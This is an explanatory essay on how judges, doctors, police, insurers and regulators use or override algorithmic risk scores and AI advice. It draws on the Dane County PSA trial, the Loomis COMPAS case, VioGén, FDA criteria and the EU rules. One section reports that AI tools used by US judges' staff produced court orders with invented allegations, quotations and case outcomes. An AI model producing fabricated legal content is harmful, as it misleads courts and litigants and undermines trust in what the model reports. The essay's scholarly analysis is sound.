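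An opinion piece in The Hill notes that pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after it introduced risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey changed its bail laws at the same time, so the score alone cannot explain the fall.

### Leniency towards young people in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies, with the aim of sending fewer low-risk people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that after courts adopted the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But they found no detectable improvement in public safety and no net fall in incarceration, although the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. Judges also appeared to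 use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this result. Virginia's judges systematically treated young people leniently, as many judges do, even though youth raises the score. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac point out that this leniency effectively stops judges from using one of the score's most important inputs. Judges who follow the score except when sentencing young people ignore it for many of those rated most likely to reoffend, so it can do little to reduce crime.

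Simulations may therefore count some of judges' deliberate choices as mistakes. A judge who is lenient to a 20-year-old despite knowing that the risk is high has not made a prediction error, although a comparison of crime rates would count it as one. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. The objection applies less to New York's bail decisions than to Virginia's sentences, because bail law gives judges fewer aims to pursue.

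Some of the judges' departures from the scores may have done harm, even if others were lenient towards the young. A 2021 lecture announcement from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarising the study, mentions racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. Practical limits may also affect whether judges follow the scores. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia judges and examined a "treatment-resource hypothesis", under which a judge who accepts that a defendant is low risk may still choose prison if the county has no treatment programme to offer instead. Opening a clinic might then change the sentence, while improving the score would not.

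### The Dane County trial

A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a score from other changes that happen at the same time. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the design. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA, which made the allocation effectively random. The judge also had other information about the case and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

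The judge chose mainly between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. Staff could calculate a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

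| Decision and recommendation | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. The judge still went against the recommendation in roughly a quarter of cases, usually because the PSA was harsher than the judge. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the PSA to 25.6% with it.

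To measure whether decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, and randomisation gave them a neat way to do it. A needless cash bail is one imposed on somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Its frequency is

P(needless bail) = P(would stay out of trouble if released) − P(released and stayed out of trouble)

Nobody can observe the first term on the right. But because chance decided which cases came with a PSA, the term is the same for both groups, apart from sampling error, and cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. Suppose that without the PSA, 57 of every 100 people are released and stay out of trouble, and with it, 58 are. The PSA has then prevented one needless bail per 100 people.

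In the trial, the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or a violent arrest. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The judge changed some decisions after seeing the recommendation, but the decisions were no more accurate overall.

### Harsher advice and the cost of mistakes

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. No group in the trial did this, so the researchers could only calculate the highest and lowest possible differences between the PSA's performance and the judge's. Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA would have produced substantially more needless cash bail, particularly for non-white arrestees.

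This result is partly predictable from how the researchers count mistakes. Their basic measure treats a needless bail and a harmful release as equally bad, which means bail counts as the better choice only when the chance of a new arrest is above 50%. About a quarter of the people in the trial had a new arrest, so any system that sets bail more often than the judge is likely to score worse on this measure.

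The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with other weights. For violent arrests, the judge was clearly better than the PSA if a needless bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a release that ended in such an arrest. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better if a needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed hearing. Below those values, the researchers could not tell which was better. They found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which following the PSA was clearly better.

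As in New Jersey, a local framework turns the PSA's scores into advice, so the framework may produce poor recommendations even if the scores rank people well. The researchers estimated that the best policy would show judges the PSA only when its failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores were fairly high and it flagged a risk of violence. Even that policy would have reduced the error rate by only about 0.01 compared with never showing judges the PSA.

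They also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, giving it the same facts about each arrestee that the PSA uses. It also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Newer models are far more capable, but they would face the same difficulty without the information the judge learned at the hearing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025. It still used interim data, from around 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial and only one county, and did not cover other release conditions, such as monitoring and drug testing. It is therefore weak evidence about courts elsewhere, but it remains the strongest single test of what a PSA recommendation adds to a judge's own view.

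### Judges whose overrides help

Some judges may use a risk score well even if judges on average do not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied individual judges in a US city where the courts give them an algorithm's recommendation at bail. The records begin in October 2016, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They compared the rate of pretrial misconduct among the people each judge released with the rate there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

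Holding the release rate fixed matters because judges override for different reasons. One judge may agree with the algorithm about who is dangerous but prefer to release more people. Her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's at her own release rate, so her leniency will not count as an error. Another judge may think the algorithm has misjudged particular people. Her misconduct rate will be lower than the algorithm's if she is right and higher if she is wrong. Suppose the algorithm would release 70 people, 14 of whom would offend or miss court. If a judge also releases 70 people and 17 of them offend or miss court, her overrides have led to three more cases of misconduct.

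When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

This study and the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the recommendations, used different comparisons. The PSA in Dane County recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it, and most of its extra errors came from that harshness. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before making their comparisons. A judge may therefore be better than the recommendations at setting how many people to release but worse at choosing which ones. The two studies also examined different courts and judges, so local differences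 could explain part of the gap.

The result also does not mean that a court should forbid overrides, because the 10% of judges who do well would lose the chance to correct the algorithm. A chief judge could in principle allow only those judges to override, but judges get their authority from their office, not from a record of accurate predictions. Identifying the good judges reliably would also take many cases, since a judge with few overrides can look skilled by luck.

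### Blame and elections

Judges may face newspaper coverage and an angry electorate if they release someone who then commits a serious crime, but they usually face neither if they detain someone needlessly, because that mistake stays hidden. This imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness, according to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

A lenient recommendation could counter that pressure by giving the judge something to point to if the release goes wrong. Albright tested this idea in a later paper on Kentucky, using a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the view that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If so, the advice changes behaviour even when it contains no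 new information, and making the prediction more accurate might add little.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), also by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. More agreement with the algorithm therefore does not necessarily mean that judges are using it better.

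### Local practice and the individual case

Courthouse norms about the usual bail also influence judges and can conflict with the score. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that whether a person stays in jail before trial in Kentucky depends heavily on where they live, although the same state law applies everywhere. A judge who follows the state's default could look reckless in some counties but not in others. That would help explain why the effects of Kentucky's law were so uneven and why they faded.

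Many judges also see judging the individual as central to their job, whereas a score describes a group. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers showed judges explanations of PSA scores in the form of hypothetical changes, such as that the score would have been lower if the defendant had not missed an earlier hearing. The judges at first mistook these changes for facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying that their role was to decide about the actual person in front of them.

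This is a reasonable view of the legal duty but a less convincing theory of prediction, since a judge who relies on experience is also comparing the defendant with a group, the people the judge remembers. Those memories are probably skewed, because a released defendant who commits a violent crime is much easier to remember than hundreds who quietly return to court. Courts have still given the judges' view some support. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's highest court held that a risk score could not be the determining factor in a sentence.

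### Tools that courts adopt and ignore

A court can adopt a tool officially while its judges carry on as before. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared newsrooms that received audience figures with criminal courts that received risk scores. In both, she found that people did not use the algorithms as managers expected. Staff dragged their feet, manipulated the figures or criticised them openly. Counting how many files contained a score would have missed most of this behaviour.

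In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing risk tool that the state had recently introduced. She found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

Pruss attributes this to the tool's limited usefulness rather than to distrust of algorithms. Years of public opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to change the tool so that it no longer gave judges a risk score. Instead, it prompted them to seek more information about some defendants, usually through a pre-sentence report, which a probation officer writes about the person's background. Counties had their own norms about when to order those reports, and the prompts often did not reach judges in a useful way.

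Whether judges look at the scores affects how to interpret results like Virginia's or Dane County's. If judges never look at a score, a finding of no benefit shows only that adopting the tool made no difference. In Dane County the judge's decisions moved towards the PSA, so the judge was at least reading it. Pruss's sample was small, and her interviews cannot measure how often judges would have changed a sentence if they had received a clear score. But the interviews identify a cause that studies of court records would probably miss.

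### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police have followed their risk tool more closely than the Dane County judge followed the PSA. Since 2007 they have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a standard questionnaire, and the software rates the risk of further violence at one of five levels. Each level requires protective measures, such as regular calls or patrols. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA about 75% of the time after seeing it.

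The difference in agreement has several plausible causes. Spanish officers answer to a chain of command, whereas judges are independent. Officers enter the answers themselves, so the result reflects some of their own assessment. The system blocks half of the possible overrides, and raising a level creates work for colleagues. An officer who keeps the level can attribute it to the system.

Accepting nearly every rating is dangerous if the system misses serious threats. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of abused women found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims as negligible or low risk. These deaths are a strong reason to examine the low ratings, but the figure does not show that the system ranks women badly. Killings are rare and most women receive a low rating, so many victims will be in the low group even if the ranking is good. Suppose 90,000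 women rated as low risk face a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed and 10,000 rated as high risk face a 1 in 1,000 chance. There would be 18 deaths in the low group and 10 in the high group, although each woman in the high group faced five times the risk.

It also does not show that officers would have done better by trusting themselves. To show that, we would need to know how often officers recorded a higher risk level than the system's before seeing its result, and what happened to the women in those cases. Officers who have decided to accept the system's level have little reason to make their own assessment, so high acceptance also removes the evidence needed to judge whether that acceptance is justified.

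### Overrides as error or as lawful judgment

A judge who overrides a risk score may be making a mistake, such as overreacting to a recent crime, or a judgment that the law requires and that a risk score cannot provide. Researchers who measure only rearrests and missed hearings will tend to see mistakes, while judges who explain their own decisions will tend to describe legal judgments. There is evidence for both, but in different settings.

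At bail, there is a fairly strong case that judges err when they override risk scores. The law asks them mainly to predict whether the person will return to court and whether others will be safe, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied predicted these outcomes worse than the algorithm did. Judges have a partial defence, because the study's measure of misconduct did not capture everything a court may consider, such as the seriousness of the crime a person might commit. That defence would be more convincing if the overrides reduced at least the most serious crimes. The racial disparity Albright found is harder to defend, because no lawful aim of bail depends on whether a defendant is Black.

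At sentencing, there is a stronger case that departures from risk scores reflect lawful judgment. Virginia's judges were consistently lenient towards young people, for a reason that courts recognise. If this leniency leads to more crime, that is a drawback of the policy and does not show that the judges misunderstood the risk. A legislature could decide that the drawback is too serious and change the law.

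Better records would help to separate the two. Courts could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score, and to give a specific reason whenever they depart from it. Suppose judges release 200 people whom the score gives a 30% risk of rearrest, and cite a new job as the reason. If police arrest about 36 of them again, the job was a useful fact that the score lacked. If they arrest about 60, considering the job did not improve on the score's prediction. For a reason such as youth, researchers should check whether judges show the same leniency to similar young people whatever their race, neighbourhood or income, rather than count arrests.

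When a judge overrides a recommendation for release and detains the defendant, no one can observe how that defendant would have behaved if released, so studying these overrides needs a different method. Researchers can compare judges who receive similar cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, and look at how similar defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them. A randomised trial could go further by varying whether judges see the score and asking for their reasons. The reasons would have to be more specific than the few words that satisfied Kentucky's law, and judges would need some assurance that candid answers would not be used against them at the next election.

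## Giving reasons and answering for the decision

A defendant can appeal a sentence, and the higher court needs to know why the judge chose it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that judges misuse their discretion if they pass sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". Doctors owe patients reasons too, because patients have to consent to treatment and cannot do so sensibly without knowing why a doctor recommends it. Courts and hospitals therefore need a person who can give reasons, answer questions about them and take responsibility for mistakes.

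An unexplained score makes it harder for a judge to give reasons for a decision and to answer for it. The judge can repeat the number but cannot explain how the defendant's history produced it, and the defendant cannot question how it was reached. If the decision turns out badly, the judge can point to the score, and the company that sold it can reply that the judge was free to ignore it.

Medicine can accept unexplained methods more readily than the courts can. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. By the same argument, a hospital could trust an unexplained model that had improved patients' health in clinical trials. But no experiment can show that a defendant deserved a particular sentence, so a higher court has little to examine except the judge's reasons.

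### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a caution that the scores should not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation.

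Loomis argued on three grounds that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The court rejected all three.

| Loomis's claim | His argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He could not check the information behind his sentence | Northpointe keeps the calculation secret | He could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, and argue that the scores were wrong |
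| The sentence was not an individual one | The scores describe a group of similar people | A judge may weigh the scores with other factors, as long as they do not determine the result |
| The scores took his sex into account | Sex is an improper ground for a sentence | Including sex makes the prediction more accurate, and he had not proved that the judge relied on it |

The court's answer about secrecy deals with only part of the problem. Loomis could correct a wrong entry, such as the number of his previous arrests, but he could not argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight, because he did not know what weight it gave them. Secrecy also affected the ruling on whether the tool could take sex into account. Loomis believed that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court approved the practice without finding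 out who was right.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her colleagues had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

### Limits and warnings

The court let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It may not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

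These limits are hard to apply together. If the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely has also decided to imprison them.

The court also required every report that contains a COMPAS score to warn judges in writing that Northpointe keeps the method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

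The warnings did not help Loomis. His judge had not known about them, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge said at a later hearing that it would have been the same without the scores. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article published a few months later, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' rights. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review objected that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they did not indicate how serious the tools' flaws were and judges had little ability to evaluate the tools.

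This criticism seems right. A judge who has read the warning about minority offenders still does not know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 out of 10 as a 7 or a 5, or to disregard it. It would be more useful to know how many Wisconsin defendants with that score had gone on to commit another crime. The court expected officials to update the warning as such evidence appeared. Until then, the warning's main practical value may be that defence lawyers can quote it at the hearing.

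Two of the judges wanted to go further. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, though nobody else can check which of the two a judge has done. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which an appeal court could at least read. A provisional sentence, recorded before the judge opened the report, would be better evidence of what the sentence would have been without it than the judge's later account.

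The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Court orders drafted with generative AI

COMPAS gave the court a number without reasons. Language models create the opposite problem because they can write pages of fluent reasons that no judge has thought through.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reported that the order referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist. In New Jersey, an opinion by Judge Julien Neals misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations. Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that in October they admitted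 to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI.

A law school intern working for Neals had done legal research with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. In his letter of explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that staff had filed an early draft by mistake before anyone reviewed it. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now checks every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each case cited.

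These checks should catch invented cases, but they would not show whether the judge formed a view of the dispute or just accepted a persuasive draft. Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. An outsider would find that hard to accept when an order cites declarations nobody made, since a court's reasons are supposed to be its grounds for the decision. He removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it. The clerk's office keeps a copy, and another remains attached to a motion in the case.

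Still, the ordinary means of challenge worked here, because the litigants could look up the quotations and compare the order with the case file. Loomis had no comparable way to check his score.

### Guidance for judges in the United States and England

The US federal courts had sent interim guidance to judges and staff on July 31, 2025, about a week after Wingate replaced his order. A letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) to Grassley summarises it. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users verify all output independently, be extremely careful with novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose that they used AI. It also says that they remain accountable for the work.

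The courts never published the guidance itself. A task force has since prepared 30 recommendations and may issue further guidance within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

Binding rules have made less progress. In August 2025 the judiciary proposed Rule 707, a rule of evidence that would let courts test the reliability of a machine's opinion when no expert witness presents it. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November 2026 officials were close to shelving their rulemaking on AI, partly because of concerns that it would burden litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Rule 707 would not have helped defendants like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

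Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's public *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. They may use AI for administrative work and to summarise text, if they check the summary. The guidance recommends against using it for legal research that they cannot verify, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots did not produce convincing reasoning. Chatbots have improved since then, which weakens that objection but not the requirement to engage directly with the evidence.

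English judges generally need not disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, including any use of AI. The tax judge Christopher McNall chose to disclose in 2025 that he had used an AI tool to summarise the papers in *VP Evans v HMRC*. If a judge does not disclose using AI, the losing party can only look for errors in the judgment itself, which is how the American errors came to light. This may be enough to catch a false quotation, but it is much harder to detect that a summary left out an important document.

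The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) confirmed that AI should support judges' decisions and not replace them. The courts are piloting AI for tasks such as transcription and document summarisation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). Quebec's courts have stricter guidelines, described in Narcity's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. Judges there may not use generative AI to formulate the reasons for a decision, though they may use it to correct or translate text they have already written.

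### Advice that a clinician can check

American regulators ask whether a doctor can check a machine's advice before relying on it. A 2016 statute exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must be intended to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations (quoted in FDA, 2026), so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

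If software fails these criteria, the FDA often reviews it before sale. It is reasonable to separate advice the doctor can check from tools the regulator oversees, because a doctor with no time to examine a recommendation needs some other reason to trust it.

The January 2026 revision changed how FDA interprets the statute but not the statute itself. Under the earlier guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. FDA now considers urgency mostly under the fourth criterion, along with how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. One passage still applies the old approach, possibly by oversight. FDA also used to object to software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It will no longer enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, according to the law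 firm Hooper Lundy.

According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. If a tool recommends an antibiotic and displays the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the relevant passage of the hospital's guideline, a doctor can check all of this in a minute or two. A commercial product that worked like Duke's Sepsis Watch, giving an unexplained score for an urgent condition, would probably not meet the criterion.

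The criterion has two weaknesses. It concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors never review anything. A general description of an algorithm also does not explain why it flagged a particular patient. COMPAS might have come fairly close to a similar standard, since its report listed many of Loomis's answers and Northpointe published a guide for practitioners. But Loomis wanted the weights, which a plain-language description might not include.

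Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for software that is sold as support but effectively makes the decision. They argue that this happens whenever a tool is too complex for anyone to assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. Their test is stricter than FDA's because it depends on the time doctors have. It may be too strict, since a doctor can sometimes check advice without knowing how the software produced it, for example by looking again at the part of a scan that the software marked.

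### Malpractice when doctor and machine disagree

A doctor who follows or overrides a machine's advice may have to defend that choice in court. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor did not act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Jurors usually decide what was reasonable, and they already know the patient was harmed.

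Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects people's judgements of a radiologist's legal liability in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied what each participant was told about AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

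| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found the problem, but half of its findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| The AI missed the problem, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

When a radiologist overrode an AI that turned out to be right, this raised the share of participants siding with the patient by 14 to 17 percentage points compared with not using AI. When both were wrong, the AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection unless participants learned how rarely its all-clears were mistaken. The AI's false alarm rate made a large difference for the brain bleed but a small one for lung cancer.

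Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it does not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. An earlier experiment, published in 2021 by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, did examine accepted advice. Doctors reduced their apparent liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care did not reduce it in the same way.

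Radiologists who expect jurors to react like this have a reason to accept AI findings they doubt. Jurors are unlikely to hear about the patients a radiologist helped by correctly overriding the AI. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording how often their tools are wrong. For example, most alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model were false, and a doctor accused of ignoring one would want the jury to know that.

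### Insurance denials and the physician's signature

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and some use software to help decide. Janhonen and colleagues describe a patient who cannot walk on level ground and whose apartment can be reached only by stairs. An algorithm that has no information about the stairs classifies the patient as fit to go home for physical therapy. The paper links this problem to a lawsuit alleging that United Healthcare used an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

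Several US states now require a person to make a health insurer's decision to deny care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers' software there must use the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. Loomis raised a similar objection to the use of group data in his sentencing. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial personally and use independent medical judgement. Texas forbids insurers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part.

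These laws let insurers approve care automatically, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.

A physician's signature does not guarantee that the physician considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way of speeding up payment for routine care. Laws that only require a physician to decide would not have prevented such quick denials, but Arizona's requirement of independent judgement at least gives a patient grounds to complain. State laws also do not cover everyone, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people at issue in the United Healthcare suit, and largely shields employers that fund their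 own health plans from state insurance rules.

### European duties of oversight and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help judges interpret facts and law, and tools that classify emergency calls, so the Act would cover a model like Copenhagen's. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

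Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital would struggle to show that it had met the authority requirement if it made a junior doctor responsible for oversight while etiquette discouraged that doctor from questioning a consultant.

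Legislation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as tools for courts and emergency calls, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, including many medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice was concerned that this would leave rejected applicants without an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, could claim that it had not decided anything. The court treated the score itself as a decision where lenders draw strongly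 on it, which gave applicants a claim against the agency. Such a decision is lawful only on limited grounds, and safeguards such as the chance to contest it and have a person intervene will usually apply.

The court did not set a level of reliance at which a score becomes a decision. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show heavy reliance, because a careful lender will also often agree with an accurate score. A better test would be whether lenders ever approved applicants who had a low score but strong evidence in their favour, such as a recent rise in income. Under the ruling, an agency's legal position also depends partly on how its customers behave, which it may not be able to observe.

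In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. In Wisconsin, nobody in the case, including the judges, examined the method because Northpointe claimed it was secret.

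### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to oversee a machine can also provide someone to blame. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, Elish wrote, as quoted by The Straits Times, a human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

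A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some of the blame, but the company's design choices had made her the last safeguard, in a job that meant watching a car drive itself for long periods.

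The best argument for keeping someone answerable is that otherwise everyone involved can blame someone else, and that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Quebec's guidelines for judges take this view, stating that "No error can be attributed to the tool used". The argument is convincing for judges. Wingate, for example, controlled his own chambers and could have checked every citation or banned the software, so it was fair to hold him responsible for the order.

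The reply is weaker when the person has little control. An insurance doctor who has one second for each claim cannot check more carefully, however much blame is at stake. A physician who receives an unexplained sepsis score can examine the patient but cannot find the fault in the model. Threatening such people mainly encourages them to protect themselves, perhaps by accepting every alert. Training helps to some extent, but it does not give a doctor more time or a better model. According to the Straits Times column, airlines teach pilots how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills.

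Institutions can separate the duty to explain a decision from the duty to pay for its failure. The doctor who treated the patient should still explain what happened, since nobody else knows why they accepted or rejected the advice. The hospital and the vendor can bear the cost of faults that only they could have prevented, such as a threshold set too high or a model that nobody tested on local patients. A hospital that wants its doctors to answer for overriding an alert would then have to tell them how often the alerts are wrong and give them time to examine the patient, or accept the liability itself.

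## Checking machine output in military intelligence and targeting

The officers who approve a missile strike usually know the target only from images and a written record, which other people may have compiled years earlier. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient, and a judge can question the defendant. An officer in Florida who doubts the record of a building in Iran has to request new imagery or find an analyst who knows the site. Software can now collect and rank thousands of these records quickly, but confirming each one still takes time.

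### How a target reaches the commander

In the US Army's planning procedure, the staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests each against what the enemy might do, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it or send the staff back to work. If software drafts the courses of action, officers can question a bad option, but they may never hear of a good one that the software left out.

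Under US joint doctrine, the targeting cycle starts with the commander setting objectives. Analysts record what each possible target does, how much the enemy depends on it and where it is vulnerable. The staff can then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence about it is accurate. They also validate it by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Units nominate targets, and a board ranks the nominations in a single list. Specialists choose weapons and estimate civilian harm, military lawyers review the proposals, and the commander approves the list.

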